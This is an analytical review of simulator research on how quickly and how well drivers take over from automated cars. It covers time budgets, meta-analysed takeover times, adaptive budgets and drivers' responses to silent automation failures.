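In 2013, *Take over!* by Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared two time budgets for taking back control. The study put 32 BMW employees, aged 28 on average, in a moving simulator whose automation drove at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The drivers did a visual search task on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console. They were told that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless it issued a takeover request. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside and revealed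 a crash in the driver's lane. At the same moment, the car sounded a tone and showed an icon. Half of the drivers were then 5 seconds from the crash and the other half 7 seconds. The next lane was empty. A separate group of 17 employees drove manually throughout and met the same crash without a warning sound.

The researchers excluded four drivers who had noticed the crash and four manual drivers who had simulator sickness or technical faults. Drivers with 5 seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds after 3.10. Some steered before they braked or did not brake at all. Liang and colleagues count whichever input came first and list mean takeover times of 2.10 and 2.89 seconds. Drivers given the two extra seconds therefore used 0.79 of them before acting, on average, and had 1.21 left for the manoeuvre.

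Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers with less time reacted faster but generally worse. The evidence that they react faster is convincing, but the evidence that they react worse is only suggestive. Drivers with 5 seconds relied more on the brake and checked their mirrors and blind spot less often than those with 7, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But the groups had only 15 and 13 drivers. The mean peak acceleration (braking and cornering combined) was 6.81 m/s² with 5 seconds and 5.67 m/s² with 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

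The contrast with manual driving was clearer. Drivers who took over reached peak accelerations two to three times as high as those of manual drivers, which were only 2.89 and 1.78 m/s². More time did not fully remove the difference. Drivers who took over with the 7-second budget had 4.11 seconds left when they acted, yet they manoeuvred more sharply than manual drivers with 5 seconds, who had about 3.77 left (excluding one who moved before the crash was visible). Bainbridge's theory predicts this for people who resume control. However, every driver who took over had also been doing the search task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of giving up the steering from that of looking away.

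### The pooled times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used simulators, and five took place in a real car. They yielded 520 mean takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, the figure used in the earlier motorway example.

The shortest and longest average takeover times come from very different tasks. In the fastest experiment, drivers had to brake as soon as a bright red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers waited almost 20 seconds before they took over. Each of the 520 takeover times is a group average, so the range understates the differences between individuals. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*,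 warned that some participants may have taken much longer than their group's mean and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They added that the meta-analysis covered takeover time but not takeover quality.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied drivers who were under no time pressure, as when a car approaches a planned motorway exit. The 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it prompted them to resume control. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so at a simulated 70 mph. A car at that speed travels 59 metres in 1.9 seconds and 804 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports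 that the median takeover time was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing.

Drivers in the experiment took up to 25.7 seconds to take over. Eureka Magazine writes that they "needed" that long, but the experiment doesn't show this. A driver who finished reading a paragraph before looking up might well have taken over in 4 seconds if the car had been heading for a wall. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between a driver's ability and motivation to take over. Both matter for a planned exit, and a car that allows only 7 seconds will often reach the exit before its driver has responded. Times measured without urgency are a much weaker guide to how quickly drivers would respond in an emergency.

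### Why the average is a poor basis for design

Takeover times are skewed to the right because no driver can react in less than a few tenths of a second, but some take many seconds. A few very slow drivers pull the mean above the median, the time by which half of the drivers have acted. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median.

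This ratio allows a rough estimate of how many drivers are slow. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form the usual bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Then

mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

so a ratio of 1.123 gives σ = 0.48. If the mean is 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42, and the time by which a share *p* of drivers have acted is

*t*(*p*) = 2.42 × e^(0.48 *z*(*p*))

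where *z*(*p*) is the corresponding point on the standard bell curve, for example 1.645 for 95 per cent. The table applies this to a car at 100 km/h with a time budget of 7 seconds.

| Share of drivers who have acted | Takeover time | Time left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 s | 4.6 s | 3.0 m/s² |
| 90% | 4.5 s | 2.5 s | 5.5 m/s² |
| 95% | 5.4 s | 1.6 s | 8.4 m/s² |
| 99% | 7.4 s | none | Collision |

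Under the skewed curve, about 1.4 per cent of drivers would reach the obstacle without touching the controls. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the figure at only 0.1 per cent. If 100,000 drivers each received one such request a month, about 1,400 would fail to act in time under the skewed curve, compared with about 100 under the symmetrical one.

These figures illustrate the problem and do not predict crash rates. The ratio comes from studies with many different time budgets, and drivers who see a crash ahead hurry more than drivers in a relaxed experiment. But the pooled data suggest that the problem gets worse when drivers are slow. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between a group's mean takeover time and its standard deviation. In the lognormal example, if σ stays the same, each second added to the mean adds almost two seconds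 to the time within which 95 per cent of drivers take over. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to consider the range of times and not just the average.

### What slows drivers down

To find what affects takeover times, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, correlated conditions with takeover times across experiments, and combined the two approaches in a statistical model. The comparisons within experiments are the best guide to causes because the rest of the set-up stays the same. The table gives the average differences, counting each study equally whether it had 20 participants or more than 100.

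| Comparison within an experiment | Difference in mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
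| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |

In their review, also from 2019 and mainly about models of driver behaviour, McDonald and colleagues attribute the largest influence to much the same factors: the time available, the secondary task, the situation on the road and earlier experience of takeovers.

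The time budget has the largest well-supported effect on takeover time. In an experiment at 60 km/h by Wu and colleagues (2024), which Liang and colleagues tabulate, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a budget of 3 seconds, 2.98 with 7, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. Drivers used some of the extra time before acting, but the time left over still grew at every step, from 0.9 to 11.9 seconds, so the slower takeovers do not mean that longer budgets impair drivers. A car that asks earlier will tend to have slower but possibly safer takeovers, so comparing takeover times between cars with different budgets could favour the less safe car.

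Secondary tasks slow drivers mainly when they occupy the eyes or the hands. Someone holding a tablet has to put it down first, which may explain why handheld devices have such a large effect. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the tablet and the fixed screen, but they had too few drivers to rule one out. In the statistical model, tasks that were only mentally demanding did not significantly lengthen takeover time. An experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) at 120 km/h fits this pattern. Younger and older drivers received an audible takeover request with a 7-second budget, either during a phone conversation or without one, in three densities of traffic. These are their mean takeover times in seconds, again from Liang and colleagues:

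| Traffic | Younger, no call | Younger, on a call | Older, no call | Older, on a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.58 | 2.76 | 2.41 | 2.62 |
| Medium | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.41 | 3.25 |
| High | 3.52 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.56 |

Averaged over the other conditions, the phone call added only 0.15 seconds. Going from low to medium traffic added 0.83 seconds, and going from medium to high added another 0.12. A plausible reason is that drivers on a nearly empty road can steer round the obstacle almost at once, but with other cars around they have to look for a gap first. A few more cars then make little difference to when they first act.

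Denser traffic can still make a takeover worse. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which 57 drivers each took over nine times in a fixed simulator at 100 km/h, with a time budget of 7 seconds. The experiment combined three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three difficulties of a memory task, in which drivers pressed a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. In denser traffic, drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. The harder memory tasks did not significantly change how hard drivers braked or steered, but they reduced the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel more at risk. A demanding conversation might therefore make a takeover more dangerous in ways that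 takeover time does not measure.

The type of signal also matters, though it is hard to say by how much. Yoon and colleagues (2019) tested every combination of a visual signal, a sound and a vibration on drivers who were talking on the phone or watching a video. According to figures reproduced by Liang and colleagues, takeovers took 2.37 seconds on average with one kind of signal, 2.06 with two and 2.09 with all three. Drivers took over only 0.2 seconds faster with sound alone than with a visual signal alone, far less than the 1.41-second difference in the pooled comparison. The pooled figure rests on few studies, and the difference probably depends on where the visual signal appears. A driver watching a video on a tablet may miss an icon behind the steering wheel for several seconds but will notice a message displayed over the video.

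Sleep and drowsiness are the least understood of the main causes. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness as a variable because many papers did not record it. They found that drivers with their eyes closed, who were not necessarily asleep, took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no task. This figure probably understates the danger of sleep, because a driver who wakes from it may stay groggy well after first moving the wheel. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Feldhütter and colleagues gave fatigued and alert drivers 5 seconds to take over. The fatigued drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing. Fatigue is a particular problem for conditional automation because a long, uneventful drive can cause it, but most experiments issue their takeover requests within minutes.

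Age is a poor predictor of takeover time. In Körber and colleagues' experiment, older drivers were on average 0.15 seconds faster than younger ones. Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers were slower when they were reading and faced no urgent hazard, taking 4.33 seconds compared with 3.61 for younger drivers. Older drivers may take their time when they can, or may need longer to put down a book, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age across all the studies. Times also vary more within each age group than between them. The standard deviations in Körber and colleagues' groups were roughly 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, so knowing a driver's age would be little help in setting how long the car should allow.

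Practice makes takeovers much faster, an effect that experimenters can easily overlook. Drivers were a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first. The pooled average of 2.72 seconds includes experiments with repeated takeovers, so it may be too low for owners whose cars rarely issue an urgent request, even before accounting for slow drivers.

### How much time is enough

Gold and colleagues found effects of automation even with the usual time budget of 7 seconds. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take over in its road system, according to Liang and colleagues. The car also travels farther in the same number of seconds at higher speeds. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

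The most detailed attempt to work out a sufficient budget is the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues, who proposed adding a takeover buffer to the predicted takeover time. They reviewed 100 articles, including six earlier reviews, and from them extracted 23 factors that influence takeover time and 38 indicators of how well a takeover went. This variety helps to explain why experiments are so hard to compare. They also tabulated 11 experiments in which researchers had suggested a budget, ranging from 5 to 15 seconds.

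Liang and colleagues estimated how large the buffer should be by subtracting the typical takeover time from the suggested budget in the ten of eleven experiments that reported takeover times. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds, and the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds. On this estimate, the buffer should be two to three times as long as the takeover time, so most of the budget should be for what the driver does after the first input. This is a useful correction to research that concentrates on making drivers respond faster.

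The mean buffer of 6.00 seconds is a rough estimate. It falls to 5.34 seconds without Wu and colleagues' experiment, which had a suggested budget of 15 seconds and a buffer of 11.92 seconds. Three experiments suggested only a lower limit, such as "at least 7 seconds", and the calculation uses that limit as the suggested budget. Most importantly, in 8 of the 11 experiments the suggested budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. If a study compares 4 and 7 seconds and finds 7 better, drivers may still need more than 7. The mean buffer may therefore reflect the budgets that researchers chose to test as much as what drivers need.

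Liang and colleagues also claim that a budget can be too long. They draw a curve in which takeover outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, peak, and then gradually decline. The decline could come from the apparent false alarms mentioned earlier, or from drivers who respond early, have to wait, and come to find the system tiresome.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for the decline is thin. The curve is not based on measured values, and the 8 experiments just mentioned cannot show a peak because they tested no budgets beyond it. Huang and Pitts (2022), whom Liang and colleagues cite for the danger of false alarms, compared budgets of 4 and 7 seconds. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, but their criterion was efficiency as well as safety. Liang and colleagues cite them for the finding that safety stops improving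 much as budgets become very long, which is a plateau rather than a decline. Yin and Pan (2020) found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

The best evidence that a long time budget can do harm comes from a 2025 experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues, who are not the team behind the meta-analysis. They varied the interval between a first and a second warning. Drivers were most satisfied with 7 seconds, and with 9 they gave more attention to the secondary task. This supports the idea that drivers' attention drifts if nothing happens after a warning, although this interval is not quite the same as a time budget.

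The shape of the curve also depends on how the outcome is measured. Liang and colleagues combine safety with comfort and the driver's own impressions. They say that safety and quality stay high after the peak, so the decline is mostly in efficiency and experience. The curve could stay almost flat if safety has a large weight in the combined score, or drop steeply if comfort does. It therefore doesn't give an engineer who wants to prevent crashes a good reason to shorten the time budget.

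An experiment could settle the matter by giving matched groups of drivers 5, 10, 20 or 40 seconds to take over before the same hazard and reporting safety and comfort separately. The drivers would also need to experience several requests on earlier days. People learn to ignore alarms through experience, so a single takeover with a long time budget would probably look harmless even if long budgets caused harm after many requests. Liang and colleagues also call for experiments with time budgets that range from very short to excessively long.

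### A different budget for each driver

If some drivers need 2 seconds and others 6, a fixed time budget will be too short for some or unnecessarily long for others. To avoid this, a car with an adaptive time budget continuously estimates how long its driver would take to respond, adds a buffer, and issues the request when the time left before the hazard equals the sum. Cameras can track the driver's gaze, sensors in the wheel and pedals can detect hands and feet, and the car already measures the traffic around it. In their review, Liang and colleagues call gaze signals consistently validated but rate visual attention only as "emerging" in their table of predictors, so it is unclear how far a designer can rely on gaze signals.

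The Delft experiment supplied values for the buffer. After each of the nine takeovers, drivers moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted more than the 7 seconds they had. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover time from each preferred budget. Drivers who had taken over quickly preferred a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and those who had taken 3 seconds or more preferred 5.30. The proposed rule is therefore

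time budget = *T* + 6.35 s if the predicted takeover time *T* is at most 3 s

time budget = *T* + 5.30 s if *T* is longer than 3 s

For a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.4 seconds, the time budget is 8.75 seconds, so at 100 km/h the car would request a takeover 243 metres before the hazard.

The rule has an odd consequence at the threshold. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, while a slower driver with a predicted 3.5 seconds gets only 8.80. Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the typical takeover times and preferred budgets, which avoids the jump:

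preferred budget = 0.86*T* + 6.14 s

This line gives the two drivers 8.63 and 9.15 seconds, in the sensible order. It also shows that the preferred buffer hardly depends on the takeover time. But every takeover in the experiment required the same single lane change, and drivers might well want a larger buffer before a harder manoeuvre.

A more basic limitation of the experiment as evidence on safety is that the time budget was always 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that driving quality and satisfaction were best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds, but the buffer was the 7 seconds minus the takeover time, so a driver who needed 5 seconds to respond had a buffer of 2. The drivers with long buffers were the ones who responded quickly, and they may also have been better drivers or faced easier traffic. The data therefore cannot show that giving the slow driver another 3 seconds would have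 produced an equally good takeover. To test that, the experimenters would have had to vary the budget.

Liang and colleagues tested the adaptive rule only by calculation, and nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget. The rule's average error in matching drivers' preferred budgets was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. This gain is modest, and the baseline was weak, since drivers had already said that 7 seconds was too short. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done as well or better. The comparison also seems to use the same drives from which they derived the buffers, as well as measured takeover times, which a car would have to predict.

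Takeover performance is difficult to predict. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, with 466 usable takeovers out of 513. The researchers used machine learning to find which information improves predictions. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, while spare capacity (the driver's ability minus the demands of the task) mattered more for the quality of the takeover. But part of this information came from questionnaires that drivers filled in after the takeover, so a car could not use it to decide when to request one.

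If the car predicts a takeover time of *T* and the driver takes *T* + *e*, the time left is the buffer minus *e*. The table shows this for a car at 100 km/h that predicts 3.5 seconds and therefore allows 8.80 seconds.

| Actual takeover time | Prediction error | Time left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 2 s too long | 7.3 s | 1.9 m/s² |
| 3.5 s | None | 5.3 s | 2.6 m/s² |
| 5.5 s | 2 s too short | 3.3 s | 4.2 m/s² |
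| 6.5 s | 3 s too short | 2.3 s | 6.0 m/s² |
| 7.5 s | 4 s too short | 1.3 s | 10.7 m/s² |

Underestimating the takeover time is more dangerous than overestimating it. Overestimating it by 2 seconds reduces the required braking by 0.7 m/s², but underestimating it by 2 seconds adds 1.6 m/s², and underestimating it by 4 seconds makes the collision practically impossible to avoid by braking. A model that is right on average can therefore still be dangerous, and it is safer to predict a time that the driver will probably not exceed. With the lognormal curve above, 95 per cent of drivers act within 5.4 seconds. Li and colleagues (2021) found that at least 4 more seconds were necessary as a buffer to keep collisions below their chosen limit. Together, these give a time budget of about 9.4 seconds for drivers about whom the car has no specific information. The more reliably the car can identify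 drivers who take over quickly, the more it can shorten the budget for them.

The prediction also depends on the time budget, because drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, each extra second of budget lengthened the takeover time by about 0.4 seconds, leaving only 0.6 seconds of additional buffer. At that rate, the car has to request a takeover about 1.7 seconds earlier to gain one more second of buffer. The effect seems to weaken with longer budgets, since each extra second between 7 and 11 seconds lengthened the takeover time by only about 0.1 seconds in Wu and colleagues' experiment. A model trained only on takeovers with a 7-second budget would not capture how takeover time changes with the budget.

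A longer time budget also requires the car to detect the hazard early enough. In 9.4 seconds, a car travels 260 metres at 100 km/h and almost 340 metres at 130 km/h. No sensor on the car can detect a crash that far ahead if a lorry hides it. Liang and colleagues therefore intend their adaptive budget for situations that are not time-critical, and say that in a sudden emergency the car should immediately request a takeover or take evasive action.

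When time is short, braking by the car can help more than a better prediction. If the car in the original motorway example brakes gently at 1 m/s² from the moment of the request, it reaches the roadworks after 8.2 seconds instead of 7. At 2 m/s², it stops just short of them without the driver's help.

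## Simulator experiments in which the car gives no warning

A car can brake early or request a takeover early only if it has detected the hazard. In a silent failure, it has missed the hazard or lost the ability to respond, and it keeps driving without warning the driver.

### Working out that the car is wrong

Without a takeover request, the driver has to notice that the car is behaving oddly, judge that it will not correct itself, and act. Judging this takes time because automation that works properly may still drive differently from how the driver would. For example, adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows to keep a gap to the car ahead, may brake a little later than the driver would. A driver who sees the gap shrinking cannot tell at first whether the system is late or has failed, and waiting to find out leaves less time to brake.

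When a lane-keeping system fails, the driver can have very little time to react. Suppose the system stops steering at 100 km/h while the car is pointing half a degree to the right. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on that side, so it reaches the line after 3.5 seconds. But every car wanders a little within its lane, and if the driver mistakes the first 0.3 metres of drift for this, 1.2 of the 3.5 seconds pass before anything seems wrong.

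Drivers can foresee some silent failures more easily than others. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019) distinguishes predictable failures, which have cues outside the car, from unpredictable ones. Worn lane markings could be such a cue for a driver who knows the system has trouble with them.

Without a warning, researchers have to measure takeover time from another starting point. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, reviewed 83 articles on takeovers and found that takeover time was generally measured from the start of the event that made the takeover necessary. The same definition is used here for silent failures, so takeover time includes the time the driver takes to notice the failure.

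### Supervising with and without a request

*Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* (Gallouin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a French study, gives the clearest comparison of supervision with and without a warning. Forty drivers aged 20 to 43 each completed 16 short motorway drives in a fixed simulator. The automation drove at 90 km/h for between two and a little over four minutes, until a critical situation arose that the driver could escape by braking or changing lane. Drivers had an average of 4.2 seconds to respond, in which a car at that speed travels 105 metres.

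Each driver completed four drives in each of four conditions. In two conditions the driver supervised, one with a takeover request and one without. In the third, the driver played a timed word game on a touchscreen, and in the fourth, the driver lay in a reclined seat with eyes closed. Both of these conditions included a request. The experiment yielded 630 usable takeovers, and the percentages below assume that these were spread evenly over the conditions.

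| What the driver was doing | Takeover request | Collisions | Takeovers without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising | No | 48 | 70% |
| Supervising | Yes | 24 | 85% |
| Playing a word game | Yes | 27 | 83% |
| Lying back with eyes closed | Yes | 40 | 75% |

Supervisors collided twice as often without a takeover request as with one. Gallouin and colleagues give no significance test for this difference, but if the takeovers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand experiments.

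Slow detection seems to explain many of the extra collisions. Mean takeover times were short in every condition, from 1.01 seconds for supervisors with a request to 1.41 seconds for drivers with their eyes closed. With a stationary obstacle and the average time budget, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² can wait up to 2.6 seconds before braking and still stop, so the average driver had time to spare. Among drivers who collided, however, those without a request acted significantly later than those in the other conditions.

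Gallouin and colleagues suggest that supervisors neglected their task, but this is a guess because they had not yet analysed where the drivers looked. A driver who watched the road throughout but trusted the car to brake would also have acted late. Test-track experiments with attentive drivers can examine that possibility more directly. The takeover times are also slightly uncertain, because they were measured from the request and one condition had none. In that condition, timing presumably started when the request would have come.

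More surprisingly, the drivers playing the game, who had no time to look at the road, had 27 collisions, while the unwarned supervisors had 48. This suggests that a distracted driver with a dependable warning is safer than a supervisor without one. The warning has to be dependable because the players relied entirely on the request to take over. If they had collided every time a request failed to arrive, they would have lost their advantage once about one request in six was missing.

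McDonald and colleagues also compared separate groups of drivers with and without a takeover request. In the articles they reviewed, a request was among the strongest influences on takeover time. Drivers who received one acted sooner but made more rapid steering corrections. There was too little evidence to say how a request affects braking, and few studies had examined silent failures.

Their own experiment placed 64 drivers in a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another under automated control. None of the drivers had used an automated car before. Half received an alert when the automation failed, and half never did. Every driver met two kinds of event, an obstacle coming into view and a vehicle ahead braking unexpectedly, each in a critical and a less critical version. Because the groups were separate, drivers in the no-alert group had not learned from an earlier drive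 to wait for an alert.

McDonald and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to the drivers' responses. Models based on how quickly the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view did better than a conventional model based on reaction time. This suggests that how long drivers take to take over after a silent failure depends heavily on how fast the visual evidence builds up.

### How visual evidence leads to braking

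As a driver closes in on another vehicle, its image on the retina expands. Looming is the rate of this expansion divided by the size of the image. For a vehicle of width *w* at distance *d*, the image has an angular size of about *w*/*d*. If the gap is closing at speed *v*, looming is therefore

looming = *v*/*d* = 1 / time to collision

A gap of 40 metres that closes at 10 m/s gives a looming of 0.25 per second and a time to collision of 4 seconds.

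The simplest theory would be that drivers brake when looming reaches a fixed value. In the evidence-accumulation account, drivers instead add up looming over time, so weak evidence that lasts can have the same effect as strong evidence that is brief. Svärd and colleagues developed a model of this kind for emergency braking in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (2017). Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, extended it to adaptive cruise control that fails to brake. The accumulated evidence *A* changes at the rate

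d*A*/d*t* = *kε*(*t*) − *m* + *ν*(*t*)

and the driver brakes when *A* reaches 1. Here *ε* is the actual looming minus the looming that the driver expects, and *k*, the gain, sets how strongly this surprise counts. The term *m* stands for all other evidence for and against braking, and *ν* is random noise.

For a driver who expects no looming, with *m* and the noise set to zero, the equation has a simple solution. If the gap was *D* at the start and is now *d*, the accumulated evidence is

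*A* = *k* ln(*D*/*d*)

so the driver brakes when the gap has shrunk to *D*e^(−1/*k*). Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues estimated *k* at 2.7 for manual driving, which means that drivers brake when the gap is down to 69 per cent of its original length.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 69 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 3.5 m/s². The adaptive cruise control in the car behind does nothing. The table compares a driver who was controlling the distance without cruise control with two drivers who relied on it. The first of these two expects half of the looming, because even a working system would let the gap shrink somewhat. The second expects none but has a lower gain of 1.1, which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues chose to represent a driver who has become less alert while monitoring. The last column gives the constant deceleration that each driver then needs to avoid a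 collision.

| Driver | Starts braking after | Remaining gap | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relying on automation | 3.5 s | 48 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| Expects half of the looming | 4.6 s | 33 m | 7.3 m/s² |
| Has a lower gain | 4.9 s | 28 m | 8.7 m/s² |

If drivers brake little more than a second later, they need an emergency stop instead of firm braking. Seppelt and Lee's earlier model, in which drivers brake 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds, gives 5.0 seconds for the same case.

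Trust could delay braking by changing what the driver expects. A driver who is confident that the system will slow the car treats a shrinking gap as part of normal operation. The model also implies that a system that habitually brakes late could delay the driver's braking more than one that brakes early, because the driver learns to disregard more looming.

Trust could also raise the threshold, if the driver demands more evidence before overruling a system that has always been right. When *m* and the noise are both zero, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect as lowering the gain from 2.7 to 1.8. The driver in the example brakes after 4.1 seconds in either case, so braking times alone can't show whether a driver is trusting or drowsy.

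Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested the predictions in a simulator. They compared ordinary cruise control, which leaves all braking for traffic to the driver, with adaptive cruise control that failed without warning. Drivers braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than with ordinary cruise control. With both systems, they braked sooner when the car ahead braked harder. The later braking supports the prediction from Parasuraman and Riley's work that reliance on automation delays the response to its errors, but it does not show that trust caused the delay.

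Researchers can vary how hard the car ahead brakes to test whether drivers brake late because they expect the system to brake or because they are less alert. The equation predicts that lower gain, which represents reduced alertness, delays braking by 1.6 seconds when the car ahead brakes at 2.5 m/s², but by only 1.2 seconds at 4.5 m/s². If drivers instead expect the system to brake, the delay should change much less. Both versions fitted the braking times well. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues see an advantage in the expectation version because it predicts average braking times for both systems with the same parameters.

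We can be less confident in the exact numbers than in the general mechanism. The estimate of *k* is based on average braking times from five experiments, and drivers in the new experiment braked faster than the models predicted, so the researchers had to refit them. The equations also assume that the driver is looking ahead, because a driver who is reading a message sees no looming to accumulate.

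### Hazard type and mental distraction

If the visible scene largely determines when and how drivers respond, the kind of hazard should matter more than a purely mental task. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested both influences on 38 drivers. The hazards were a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, and a crashed or stationary vehicle blocking the left lane. Each driver met both hazards with no other task, during a conversation, and during a spoken memory test that required comparing each item with the one two places earlier, for a total of six takeovers. A spoken request preceded each takeover, so the results do not show how well drivers detect silent failures.

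Without a secondary task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds from their first input to stop or clear the pedestrian, compared with 8.6 seconds for the crash. They also braked harder on average for the pedestrian. Azimi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, since a driver can plan a path round a stationary vehicle but has to keep watching a person who may move again.

Neither secondary task had a significant effect on this duration. The estimated effect was −0.4 seconds for the conversation and +0.1 seconds for the memory test, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals extended more than 2 seconds either side, so the experiment could have missed a difference that matters on the road. Both tasks also left the driver's eyes and hands free, so the result is little evidence about the effect of reading or holding a phone.

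The fixed order of events weakens the comparison of hazards. A companion paper, *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), reports that the pedestrian always came before the crash. Drivers may have handled the crash faster partly because they had just practised a takeover. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the second takeover was about a second faster than the first, but that figure measures the time until the first input, so it cannot show how much of the 6.5-second difference is due to practice. The simulator also logged the car's movements only once a second, which is too infrequent to capture the details of steering and braking.

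Hakiminejad and colleagues also examined the time to the first input. It was longest when drivers were in conversation when they met the pedestrian. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no secondary task differed significantly from another, or from no task, within the same hazard. Conversation may delay drivers, as they suggest, but these data do not establish it.

Drivers rated the memory test as less mentally demanding than having no task, and their skin conductance also suggested lower arousal. Azimi and colleagues think waiting for a rare event may itself be demanding, which would mean that a supervisor who appears to be doing nothing is not resting. They also suggest that drivers may have put little effort into the tasks and watched the road instead. To find out whether a light task helps supervisors, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with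 silent failures and count how many drivers catch them.

### Requested and voluntary takeovers

Drivers who notice a silent failure take over without being asked, but drivers may also take over unasked when nothing has failed. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, compared requested takeovers with voluntary ones, in which drivers chose to drive. The analysis covers 304 takeover attempts by 104 people wearing virtual reality headsets. One group made only requested takeovers, another only voluntary ones, and a third made both.

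Voluntary takeovers were smoother than requested ones. In the 4 seconds after the first voluntary takeover, drivers slowed by an average of 0.50 m/s², compared with 0.94 m/s² after a requested one. They also varied their acceleration less and kept a steadier path. However, they could choose a convenient moment, while drivers who received a request had to avoid an obstacle such as a broken-down car, so the difference does not show that drivers take over better without a warning. In a silent failure, drivers have to recognise the need to act themselves and have only as much time as the hazard allows. Records of ordinary driving are a better source of evidence on voluntary takeovers in everyday traffic.

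Ansar and Farooq also found that drivers' acceleration became somewhat steadier over successive voluntary takeovers, though only 14 of the observations came from a third or later takeover. For requested takeovers, they analysed response times with a survival model, which estimates how likely drivers are to respond at each moment if they have not yet done so. This likelihood was 2.34 times as high for drivers who had been through a change of control before. By the time half of the inexperienced drivers had responded, about 80 per cent of otherwise similar experienced drivers would have done so (1 − 0.5^2.34). General familiarity with automated vehicles had a smaller estimated effect, which was not statistically significant.

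Experience of handovers may therefore help more than knowing about the technology. But Ansar and Farooq did not assign experience at random, and they excluded attempts that ended in a crash from this analysis. A second model, which used a neural network, gave a similar result for prior changes of control but reversed the effect of having two to five years' driving experience. It was only slightly better than guessing at ranking drivers in new data by speed of response.

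### Only the first failure is a surprise

The participants in this virtual-reality experiment knew the procedure and their task. They took 2.63 seconds on average to respond. Ansar and Farooq multiplied this by 1.35, a correction used with road-design standards, to estimate a response time of 3.55 seconds for an unexpected event. This correction may give a reasonable average, but it cannot account for a surprised driver who never responds.

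The main flaw in experiments on silent failures is that participants come to expect them. After the first failure, they know that the automation can fail and that the researchers want to see how they respond. In the French experiment, all 16 drives ended in a critical situation, so drivers soon had reason to expect one every few minutes. About 70 per cent of the takeovers without a request avoided a collision, but the share could be much lower among owners whose cars have worked perfectly for months.

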